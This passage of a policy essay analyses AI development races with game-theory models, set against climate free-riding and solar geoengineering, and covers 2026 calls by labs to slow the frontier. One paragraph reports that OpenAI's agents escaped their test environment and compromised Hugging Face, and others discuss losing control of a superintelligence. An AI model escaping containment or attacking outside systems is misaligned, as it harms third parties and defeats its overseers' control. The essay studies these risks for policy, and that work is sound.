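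Both sides then spent heavily on elections, and the AI industry was split between them. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

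*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties in the November 2026 elections campaigned on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly disputes about who bears the burdens of AI. They show that distributive politics has reached AI, but they are weaker evidence of why governments neglect the risk of catastrophe.

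*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. This is some evidence against the simplest distributive account, in which the side with the most concentrated interests wins. But one election with a large national swing can't settle whether that account is right, and a strong federal law would still need Trump's signature.

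The dispute over Anthropic's proposals shows how hard it can be to tell winners from losers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for developers to slow down together. In November 2026 he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". That is an accusation that the company is seeking rules that serve its own interests, for example by keeping out competitors.

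Colgan and colleagues describe the same behaviour in climate politics, where a company may support a costly policy because the policy will cost its competitors more. If Sacks is right, distributive conflict still explains the fight, but regulation benefits the leading developers and hurts their smaller rivals.

Which companies the rules hurt depends largely on how they are written. A test that costs every developer $20 million per model would hurt a start-up far more than Anthropic. Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, which would mainly constrain whoever is ahead. The wait seems unlikely to keep small companies out, though it could help a developer in second place.

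### Telling the two apart, and combining them

Governments' statements are a poor guide to their motives. In *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, Aldal compared statements by the five countries that strengthened their climate pledges in 2022 (Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates). The countries used the language of collective action more often at UN conferences than at home, and the two democracies talked about domestic winners and losers more than the other three did. Officials may simply have chosen arguments to suit their audience.

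A better test would be a change abroad that leaves domestic interests as they were. American opponents of AI rules often say that restraint would give China the lead. If China accepted limits that the United States could verify, and those opponents then dropped their objections, fear of acting alone would have been a real obstacle. If they switched to a new argument, they probably objected because the rules would hurt them. A second test would be to compensate those who would lose from the rules while China stayed unrestrained. If that ended the opposition, the obstacle was domestic.

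Melnick, citing Kennard and Schnakenberg, notes that disagreement within countries is compatible with free-riding between them. The earlier example of AI safety rules can show how the two combine. The rules cost the adopting country $10 billion, and governments differed in how much of the benefit they counted. Suppose now that AI companies bear the whole cost, and that their lobbying makes the government count each dollar they lose as several.

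| Benefit the government counts | Company losses count once | Count 4 times | Count 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK only ($3 billion)** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **US only ($26 billion)** | Adopt | Reject | Reject |
| **Whole world ($100 billion)** | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

In the middle column, the United States rejects the rules because it ignores the benefit to foreigners and gives extra weight to its companies' losses. Correcting either fault would change its decision, so neither can be singled out as the real obstacle. A treaty that led it to count the world's benefit would work, and so would compensating the companies out of general taxation, since their losses would no longer count extra. In the last column, a treaty alone would fail. Compensation alone would fail in Britain, where the rules would cost $10 billion and return only $3 billion, so even a government that favoured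 no one would reject them.

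## The view that AI is a race in which each racer endangers itself

Britain rejected the safety rules in the last example because most of the benefit would have gone to other countries. That reasoning makes sense for a polluter, which bears little of the damage it causes. But a government that lost control of a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task, could lose its army, its economy and its citizens' lives. The country would lose everything it had, even though its loss would be a small share of the world's.

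People who see AI as this kind of race think that a purely selfish state has good reason to hold back, and that it races only because it expects others to. If they are right, negotiators have to convince each side that the other will stop too, but they don't have to persuade anyone to make sacrifices for foreigners.

### One race at three levels of risk

Suppose two rivals can each race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, each side gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A catastrophe leaves each side with −10, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if neither side races, *p* if one does and *q* if both do.

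Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p* on average. Pausing while the other side races is worth −10*p*, and mutual racing is worth 1 − 11*q*.

| Risk if one races, if both race | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%, 5%** | 3 | 4.25 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| **20%, 20%** | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| **20%, 35%** | 3 | 2 | −2 | −2.85 |

If the risk is 5%, racing has a higher payoff than pausing whether the rival pauses (4.25 against 3) or races (0.45 against −0.5), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20% whether one side races or both do, each side does better to pause when the other pauses (3 against 2) and to race when the other races (−1.2 against −2). This is an assurance game. If a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 35%, each side does better to pause whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty to make it pause.

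With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once *p* passes 2/15, or about 13%. Above that level, the higher the risk, the less sure each side needs to be that the other will pause before it should pause too. If *p* and *q* are both 15%, a side should pause only if it is at least 77% sure that the other will. If both are 20%, the threshold falls to 44%, and at 30% it is 22%.

If *p* and *q* are equal, a second careless developer adds nothing to the danger created by the first. A side that pauses while its rival races then gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer, including itself, so fear alone never makes pausing the best response.

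The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the optimist races whatever the other does, and the pessimist, expecting this, does better to race as well. Safety research could break up a stable pause for a similar reason. A breakthrough that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

This race also has externalities. At a 10% risk, a side that breaks a mutual pause gains half a unit, and its rival loses four. The claim is only that the danger to a racer may be large enough to deter it, even if it ignores the danger to everyone else.

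### When does danger to oneself stop a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI, knowing that they risk their own ruin. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, so when *e* is 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

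Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* among *n* similar teams, the chance of disaster is higher by *ε*. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety (*s* = 1) if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1. For two teams with enmity *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety.

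Knowing more usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. If inspectors verifying an agreement to pause also reveal how close the two sides are, they could make the race worse if the pause later fails.

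In this model, however, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's success. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that any state that puts survival first should consider a disaster at least as bad as an enemy's success. The paper addresses people who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence. They assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous.

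One danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, China might attack the project's data centres first. It might hold back because it didn't grasp the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might also hold back because it hadn't noticed the project, though a project that size is hard to hide, or because it expected to win, which implies a race too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

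A country could also lose control of the AI system it builds. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat that country's own army. The system would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

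Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so inspections could be far from perfect and still provide enough assurance.

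But the conclusion depends on the numbers, which are illustrative. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough to make both states prefer restraint. A 5% risk is hardly negligible, yet the worked example was still a prisoner's dilemma at that level. For their claim to hold, states must value survival over victory by a wider margin than the example assumes. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, the dilemma would become an assurance game at a risk of about 2%.

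They also give an example of a state that races despite its fear. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change its decision only by lowering its estimate of the chance that China builds to below 10%.

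### How bad a catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how two states' choice between racing and pausing depends on the loss from a catastrophe. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and a safe victory is worth 1. If the rivals are equally capable, the winner takes everything and small advantages in speed matter a lot, the model's formulas imply that both states race when the loss is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so promising to share the benefits of AI could make a pause easier to reach.

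A pause appeals more to the leader than to the laggard. If the leader would win an ordinary race 73% of the time, it prefers to match a rival's pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 0.4, while the laggard prefers to do so only above 2.8. Between those values, the laggard would use any pause by the leader to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues suggest that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts, voters and governments have grown more worried since 2023. Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, is a co-author. The polls and summits the paper cites show rising concern, but states weigh the harm a catastrophe would do against what they would gain by winning the race, and they may also expect to gain more than they did before.

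*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes the same comparison for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most mental work. Let *A* be the payoff for reaching AGI first, *B* the payoff for coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country beats one that rushes. If either country rushes, both lose *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from rushing ahead of a careful rival, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

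Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, because both countries expect many more rounds of those benefits. As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more. This is a reason to negotiate early, even though the danger may seem least urgent then. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

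### The belief that one can win

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game as damage builds up, because there is less to gain by polluting when the climate is ruined. It expects no such shift with AGI, because a lead doesn't wear out with use, the race may have only one round, and neither side can easily see the other's safety failures. Racing therefore stays tempting until someone wins or loses control.

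The hopeful half of that contrast is doubtful, because in Nordhaus's model stable coalitions stayed just as small when each ton did ten times as much damage. The essay's point about AGI is stronger, though it has an exception. Racing alone is the best outcome only for someone who can control what they build, and haste makes control harder. According to act65, the dilemma lasts only as long as both players believe they can race and win, but in the worked example one player who believed this was enough to make both race.

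The writer Hunter Ash does not think fear of losing control would deter a race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash's argument that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a system that worked. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

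The essay's answer is that a figure that high is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs *D* and a mutual pause is worth 0, racing alone has a negative expected value once the risk exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if *W* and *D* are equal, but 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. Some leaders may see the stakes differently. A commenter on the essay pointed out that reaching superintelligence quickly might also save an individual decision-maker from dying of old age.

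Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, raises an objection that the formula doesn't address. He argues that governments alarmed enough to want a treaty would also understand that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Any agreement would be unstable because either side could break out quickly, and each would fear that the other was about to. He also notes that climate treaties have done poorly on what seems a much easier problem. But this fear could wreck an agreement even in an assurance game, so it doesn't show that either side would cheat if it felt safe.

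### What a country should spend on its own account

Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per American, or $5,000 a year over two decades. That is a little over 5% of GDP per person, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much risk the money removed. In most scenarios of a fuller model, the right amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States, even if the country gives no weight to future generations.

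Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even when it counts only Americans alive today, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than the American government does.

These calculations support funding safety research more strongly than they support a unilateral pause. Safety research can protect a country whose developers use the results, even if its rivals do nothing. But when *p* and *q* are equal, pausing while a rival races removes none of the risk, so a government could accept Jones's calculation and still race.

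For a company, the calculation also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Shareholders can lose no more money than they invested, so if a disaster killed ten thousand strangers, their losses would be far smaller than the total harm. A developer has as much to lose as everyone else only in the very worst cases.

### The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it within two days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, as Willison noted. They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support international work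 on the tools a slowdown would need. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma because no lab could risk slowing down alone, but slowing down alone is also a mistake in an assurance game, as the 20% row of the table shows. In both games, players prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so they could sincerely sign the letter. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew its rivals had stopped, which no one could tell from the letter.

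Pachocki went further in September, writing that no lab had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea, Fauchet reports.

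OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development in August, after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause fits the view that a developer will hold back when it sees a danger to itself, and it is better evidence than a letter because OpenAI acted without waiting for a joint agreement. However, fear of lawsuits or new regulation would have had the same effect. The pause was also partial, and OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

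Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Besides proposing legislation, Anthropic took two steps on its own, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

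Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals, but it doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because countries in Nordhaus's model also make small cuts alone and larger ones together. It also isn't clear that the company gave up much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, though investors may have been reacting to something else.

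Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race. The company may still have been sincere, since Roussel and colleagues' model implies that a leader will favour a pause sooner than its rivals. For the same reason, we can infer little from a leader's offer about what its rivals would accept. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably in September, but a slower leader would have helped them catch up. By December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic had responded coolly to Amodei's proposals.

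How far a delay sets a company back is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Karpf still considered Anthropic the leader in September. But the suspension stopped people from using finished models, which may reduce a company's lead less than halting work on the next one.

A binding promise to stop if the others stop would be stronger evidence. Katzke and Futerman point out that when one player credibly makes this promise, the other has a reason to cooperate. In an assurance game, the promise is easy to believe because the player who made it would gain nothing by breaking it once the other side had stopped. None of the three proposals, the employees' letter, Pachocki's proposal and Amodei's plan, contains such a promise.

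Companies also cannot make promises on behalf of Washington or Beijing. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) argued in June that a "technological disarmament pact" between the two would make everyone feel more secure. Wagman argues that neither government gains from losing control of its AI, and proposes a narrower agreement. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development to halt when those signs appear.

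Wagman wants cheating to be easy to detect and penalized. If both governments fear losing control more than they want to win, detection should be enough. The penalties would matter if one of them still thought it could race and win.

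## The view that one actor can impose the risk on everyone

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else who learned to build the same systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, put this worry into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so it makes little difference who builds one. If they are right, one careless developer would put everyone at risk even if all the others were careful.

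No single country can impose climate change on everyone through its carbon emissions alone. If every other country stopped burning fossil fuels, warming would slow dramatically, whichever country continued. But one actor might be able to impose risk on everyone through solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

### The free driver

The best-known method is to have aircraft spray sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Volcanoes do the same, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

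Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that climate change involves two externalities with nearly opposite properties. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries free-ride and the world gets too little of it. Spraying sulphur to cool the planet is so cheap that a country in distress could do it alone, and the world may get too much. A free driver is an actor that can easily afford to act alone in a way that affects everyone, so whoever wants the most of the action sets the level for all.

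In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling, *x*. If the actual amount is *y*, each of its citizens loses

*λ*(*y* − *x*) if there is too much cooling, and (1 − *λ*)(*x* − *y*) if there is too little.

Weitzman suggests setting *λ* at 3/4 because overdoing geoengineering seems more dangerous than underdoing it, though he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. At that value, a degree too much does three times as much harm as a degree too little.

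Suppose three countries have equal populations. A wants 0.2°C of cooling, B wants 0.4°C and C wants 1°C. One degree too little cooling causes a loss of 1, and one degree too much causes a loss of 3.

| Cooling | How it comes about | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | A ban | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| **0.2°C** | Three-quarters vote | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
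| **0.4°C** | Simple majority vote | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **1°C** | C acts alone | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 4.2 |

Without rules, C sprays until the planet is 1°C cooler. A and B can add cooling but can't remove it or opt out of it. The total loss is 4.2, more than twice the loss if cooling were banned.

Weitzman proposes an international assembly that needs three quarters of the votes to increase cooling but only one quarter to reduce it. In the example, each of the three countries has a third of the votes, so an increase needs all three, while any one of them can force a reduction. Cooling therefore settles at 0.2°C, the level wanted by A, the most cautious country, whereas without the vote the most eager country would set the level.

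That is also the level with the smallest total loss. A slight reduction in cooling lowers the loss by 3 for everyone who thinks there is too much and raises it by 1 for everyone who thinks there is too little, so it lowers the total whenever more than a quarter of people want less cooling. A quarter is also enough to pass a reduction under the voting rule. Weitzman would weight votes by population, so the most cautious country would not always win. If A had 20% of the people and B and C had 40% each, A could not force a reduction alone, and cooling would settle at 0.4°C.

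Weitzman thinks free driving may be easier to solve than free-riding, because countries don't have to divide up the cost of expensive emission cuts. But C would have to obey the vote, and Weitzman admits that his proposal is almost surely naive because binding international votes have very few precedents. The proposal also assumes that every country weighs too much geoengineering against too little in the same way. If they don't, the vote may not produce the smallest loss.

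### Who could cool the planet, and who is trying

Weitzman used a cost estimate of about $8 billion a year and judged that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay for a sunshade "if unopposed". *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the cost of a large programme in the tens of billions of dollars a year. That is still cheap, since $30 billion a year is about 0.1% of American output.

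But money may not be the main obstacle. Horton and colleagues consider a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would need from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind nobody makes today, plus bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. They count ten states that could build such a fleet: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Aerospace companies in those states depend too heavily on government contracts to defy their governments.

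Of the ten, only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. If India tried, China could cut off the ingredients that Indian drug makers import, and either superpower could attack India's digital networks. Weitzman's argument therefore depends heavily on the condition "if unopposed". In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explore how non-state groups might get around this obstacle by cooling the planet with many small high-altitude balloons.

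No country or company was cooling the planet on a meaningful scale by late 2026, but interest was growing. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, develops reflective particles and hopes to sell its services to governments. It has raised $75 million, according to Young's (2026) *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. The company told Politico that it might begin "outdoor contained experiments" as soon as April 2026, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. It appears to have run an outdoor test, but SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the date, place and type as undisclosed. Few rules cover such work, so Stardust published its own in April, according to Hiar's (2026) *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*.

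A small American company, Make Sunsets, launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits". The amounts of gas are far too small to affect the climate. But after the company launched balloons from Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments.

Britain has one of the larger public research programmes. Its research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million to find out whether cooling could be feasible and safe, and the programme includes small outdoor experiments. Harvard gave up a planned stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of controversy. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out three phases of research, costing roughly $370 million to $1.4 billion in total, to complete before any monitored cooling begins.

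International rules have not kept up. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026). *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) cites two former government insiders who said in September that American and European policymakers were also considering the technology in private.

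### When the most optimistic actor decides

C overcools the planet because its interests differ from those of A and B. But someone may also act against the common good by mistake, even if everyone wants the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that could each cool the planet and all care only about the good of the world. Nineteen conclude that the harm would outweigh the benefits, but one concludes the opposite and goes ahead.

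Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose an action has a true value of *V*, which is negative, and each of *N* actors estimates *V* with an independent random error. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one actor correctly holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), and all of them hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

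*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

The table gives this chance for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of actors | Mildly harmful action (*V* = −1) | More harmful action (*V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16% | 2% |
| **2** | 29% | 4% |
| **5** | 58% | 11% |
| **10** | 82% | 21% |
| **20** | 97% | 37% |

Each actor judges the mildly harmful action correctly 84% of the time, but with twenty actors, at least one will almost certainly take it. The curse is weaker for the more harmful action because fewer actors mistake it for a good one. The chance that someone acts depends on how large the harm is relative to the errors in judgement, so even a terrible action is likely to be taken if people's judgements of it vary enough.

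Actors who know about the curse can become more cautious without talking to one another. If good and bad actions are equally common and the true values vary as much as the errors in the actors' estimates, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1. That cuts the chance that any of them takes the mildly harmful action from 50% to 9%. Voting works even better. If five actors go ahead only when at least three are in favour, the chance falls from 58% to 3%.

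The same mathematics applies when one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An AI treaty that every major power had to ratify would have the same weakness.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice. Many people who acted against the views of their peers seem to have been right, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if other pressures already made people too timid, the curse may have helped by pushing the other way. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. Evidence that scholars were too timid before the Enlightenment would not show that AI companies in 2026 are too timid about releasing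 models.

### Does AI fit either model?

Weitzman wrote about geoengineering, and the examples in Bostrom and colleagues' paper range from a dangerous virus to a surprise party, so applying either model to AI is an inference. Yudkowsky and Soares also think one actor is enough to put everyone at risk, but they base this on how hard a superintelligence would be to control. In Gan's model, one company's catastrophe also ruins its rivals, but companies go too fast because of competition and free-riding, not because one of them misjudges the danger.

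The closest match is probably the decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Publishing costs almost nothing once the model exists. Other people can't opt out of the consequences, and the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and publishing any one of these models would do somewhat more harm than good. If each developer decides for itself, honestly but with independent errors, the chance that at least one publishes is 82%, as shown in the table.

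Real developers' errors are not independent, because developers read the same research, hire from one another and run similar tests. If all ten always made the same error, the chance that at least one erred would be 16%, the same as for one developer. A vote among them would then not help, because they would all be wrong together.

Training a frontier model is a worse match for the free driver because it is expensive, although a sunshade is expensive too, at tens of billions of dollars a year. Whether someone acts depends on how the cost compares with what they get in return. C gets a cooler climate but no income from it, while an AI company can sell access to its model.

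Profit makes the curse worse. Suppose five developers will each release a model if they think its net harm is less than 1 unit, because their profits make up for that much. If the true harm is exactly 1 unit, each goes ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one does is 97%, up from 58% without the profits.

Profit also removes much of the advantage that Weitzman saw in free driving. An order to stop training would cost a developer revenue, and its owners might demand compensation. Governments would then have to argue over who pays, as they do with emission cuts. The high cost of training limits how many developers can reach the frontier, but it doesn't make them more careful.

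Another difference is that a sunshade needs constant upkeep. Sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, according to the Climate Systems Engineering initiative's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), so C would have to keep replacing them for as long as it wanted the cooling. That would give its opponents years to persuade it to stop. But the sunshade masks the warming caused by greenhouse gases without removing the gases, and if it failed after decades of use, temperatures could jump within a few years, as The Economist's *What if geoengineering goes rogue?* explains. A developer doesn't need to maintain an AI model after publishing it, and some other harms from AI might be impossible to undo.

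### Threats to stop a free driver

Weitzman assumes that A and B can't reverse C's cooling. He says the result would be anarchy if they could do so cheaply. Researchers have suggested two kinds of counter-geoengineering: releasing powerful greenhouse gases that warm the planet, or spraying chemicals that remove the reflective particles. In the example, A could respond to 1°C of cooling with 0.8°C of warming, and C could then spray more. Both would spend money, and the temperature might end up where it started.

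Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz modeled this contest in 2019. They found that the ability to counter-geoengineer prevents the free driver from imposing its preferred amount of cooling, but that the outcome depends on how much the countries disagree. They may end up in an escalating clash, sign a treaty against both kinds of intervention, or agree on how much to cool. Only agreed cooling reliably leaves the world better off.

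A threat also has to be believable. Around 1960 the American military planned Project West Ford, which would put a ring of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Horton and colleagues recount that in July 1962 the Soviet Union threatened to destroy any such experiment by sending needles around the Earth in the opposite direction. The United States apparently did not believe the threat. It launched the needles in May 1963, and the Soviet Union responded with a letter to the UN.

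In AI, the counterpart is a threat to disable a rival's project. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban on large training runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that such threats could keep the peace even without a ban, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centres. They argue that no state would try to gain dominance this way because each would expect that response.

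Katzke and Futerman list an attack of this kind among the dangers of a race, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of one will prevent a race. That hope depends on states being able to tell when a rival has gone too far. A fleet of spraying aircraft would be easy to spot, and so is a large data centre, but the data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous system. Sabotage also has to happen before the model is finished, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere.

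The unilateralist's curse also applies to sabotage. If several states can each attack a project they consider dangerous, the one that most overestimates the danger will attack first, and the project may be harmless. Mistaken attacks could therefore become more common as more states gain the ability to enforce restraint.

Horton and colleagues describe a gentler precedent for dealing with a third country. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign, but France switched to underground tests in the 1970s and China did so in 1980. Both faced international pressure. The United States also secretly helped France test underground, and China may have had similar help. With AI, the two leading powers could offer a third country access to models they had built and tested, on condition that it did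 not train its own.

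## Do few developers and concentrated gains make cooperation easier?

The United States and China could offer a third country access to their models in return for restraint only because few countries can build a frontier model. Climate negotiators deal with nearly two hundred governments. If AI has only a handful of players, free-riding might be a much smaller obstacle to cooperation, even if each player's incentives resemble a polluter's.

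### Shares of emissions, chips and models

| | Greenhouse gas emissions, 2025 | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 11% | 72% | 53% |
| **China** | 30% | about 10% | 32% |
| **Everyone else** | 59% | about 18% | about 15% |

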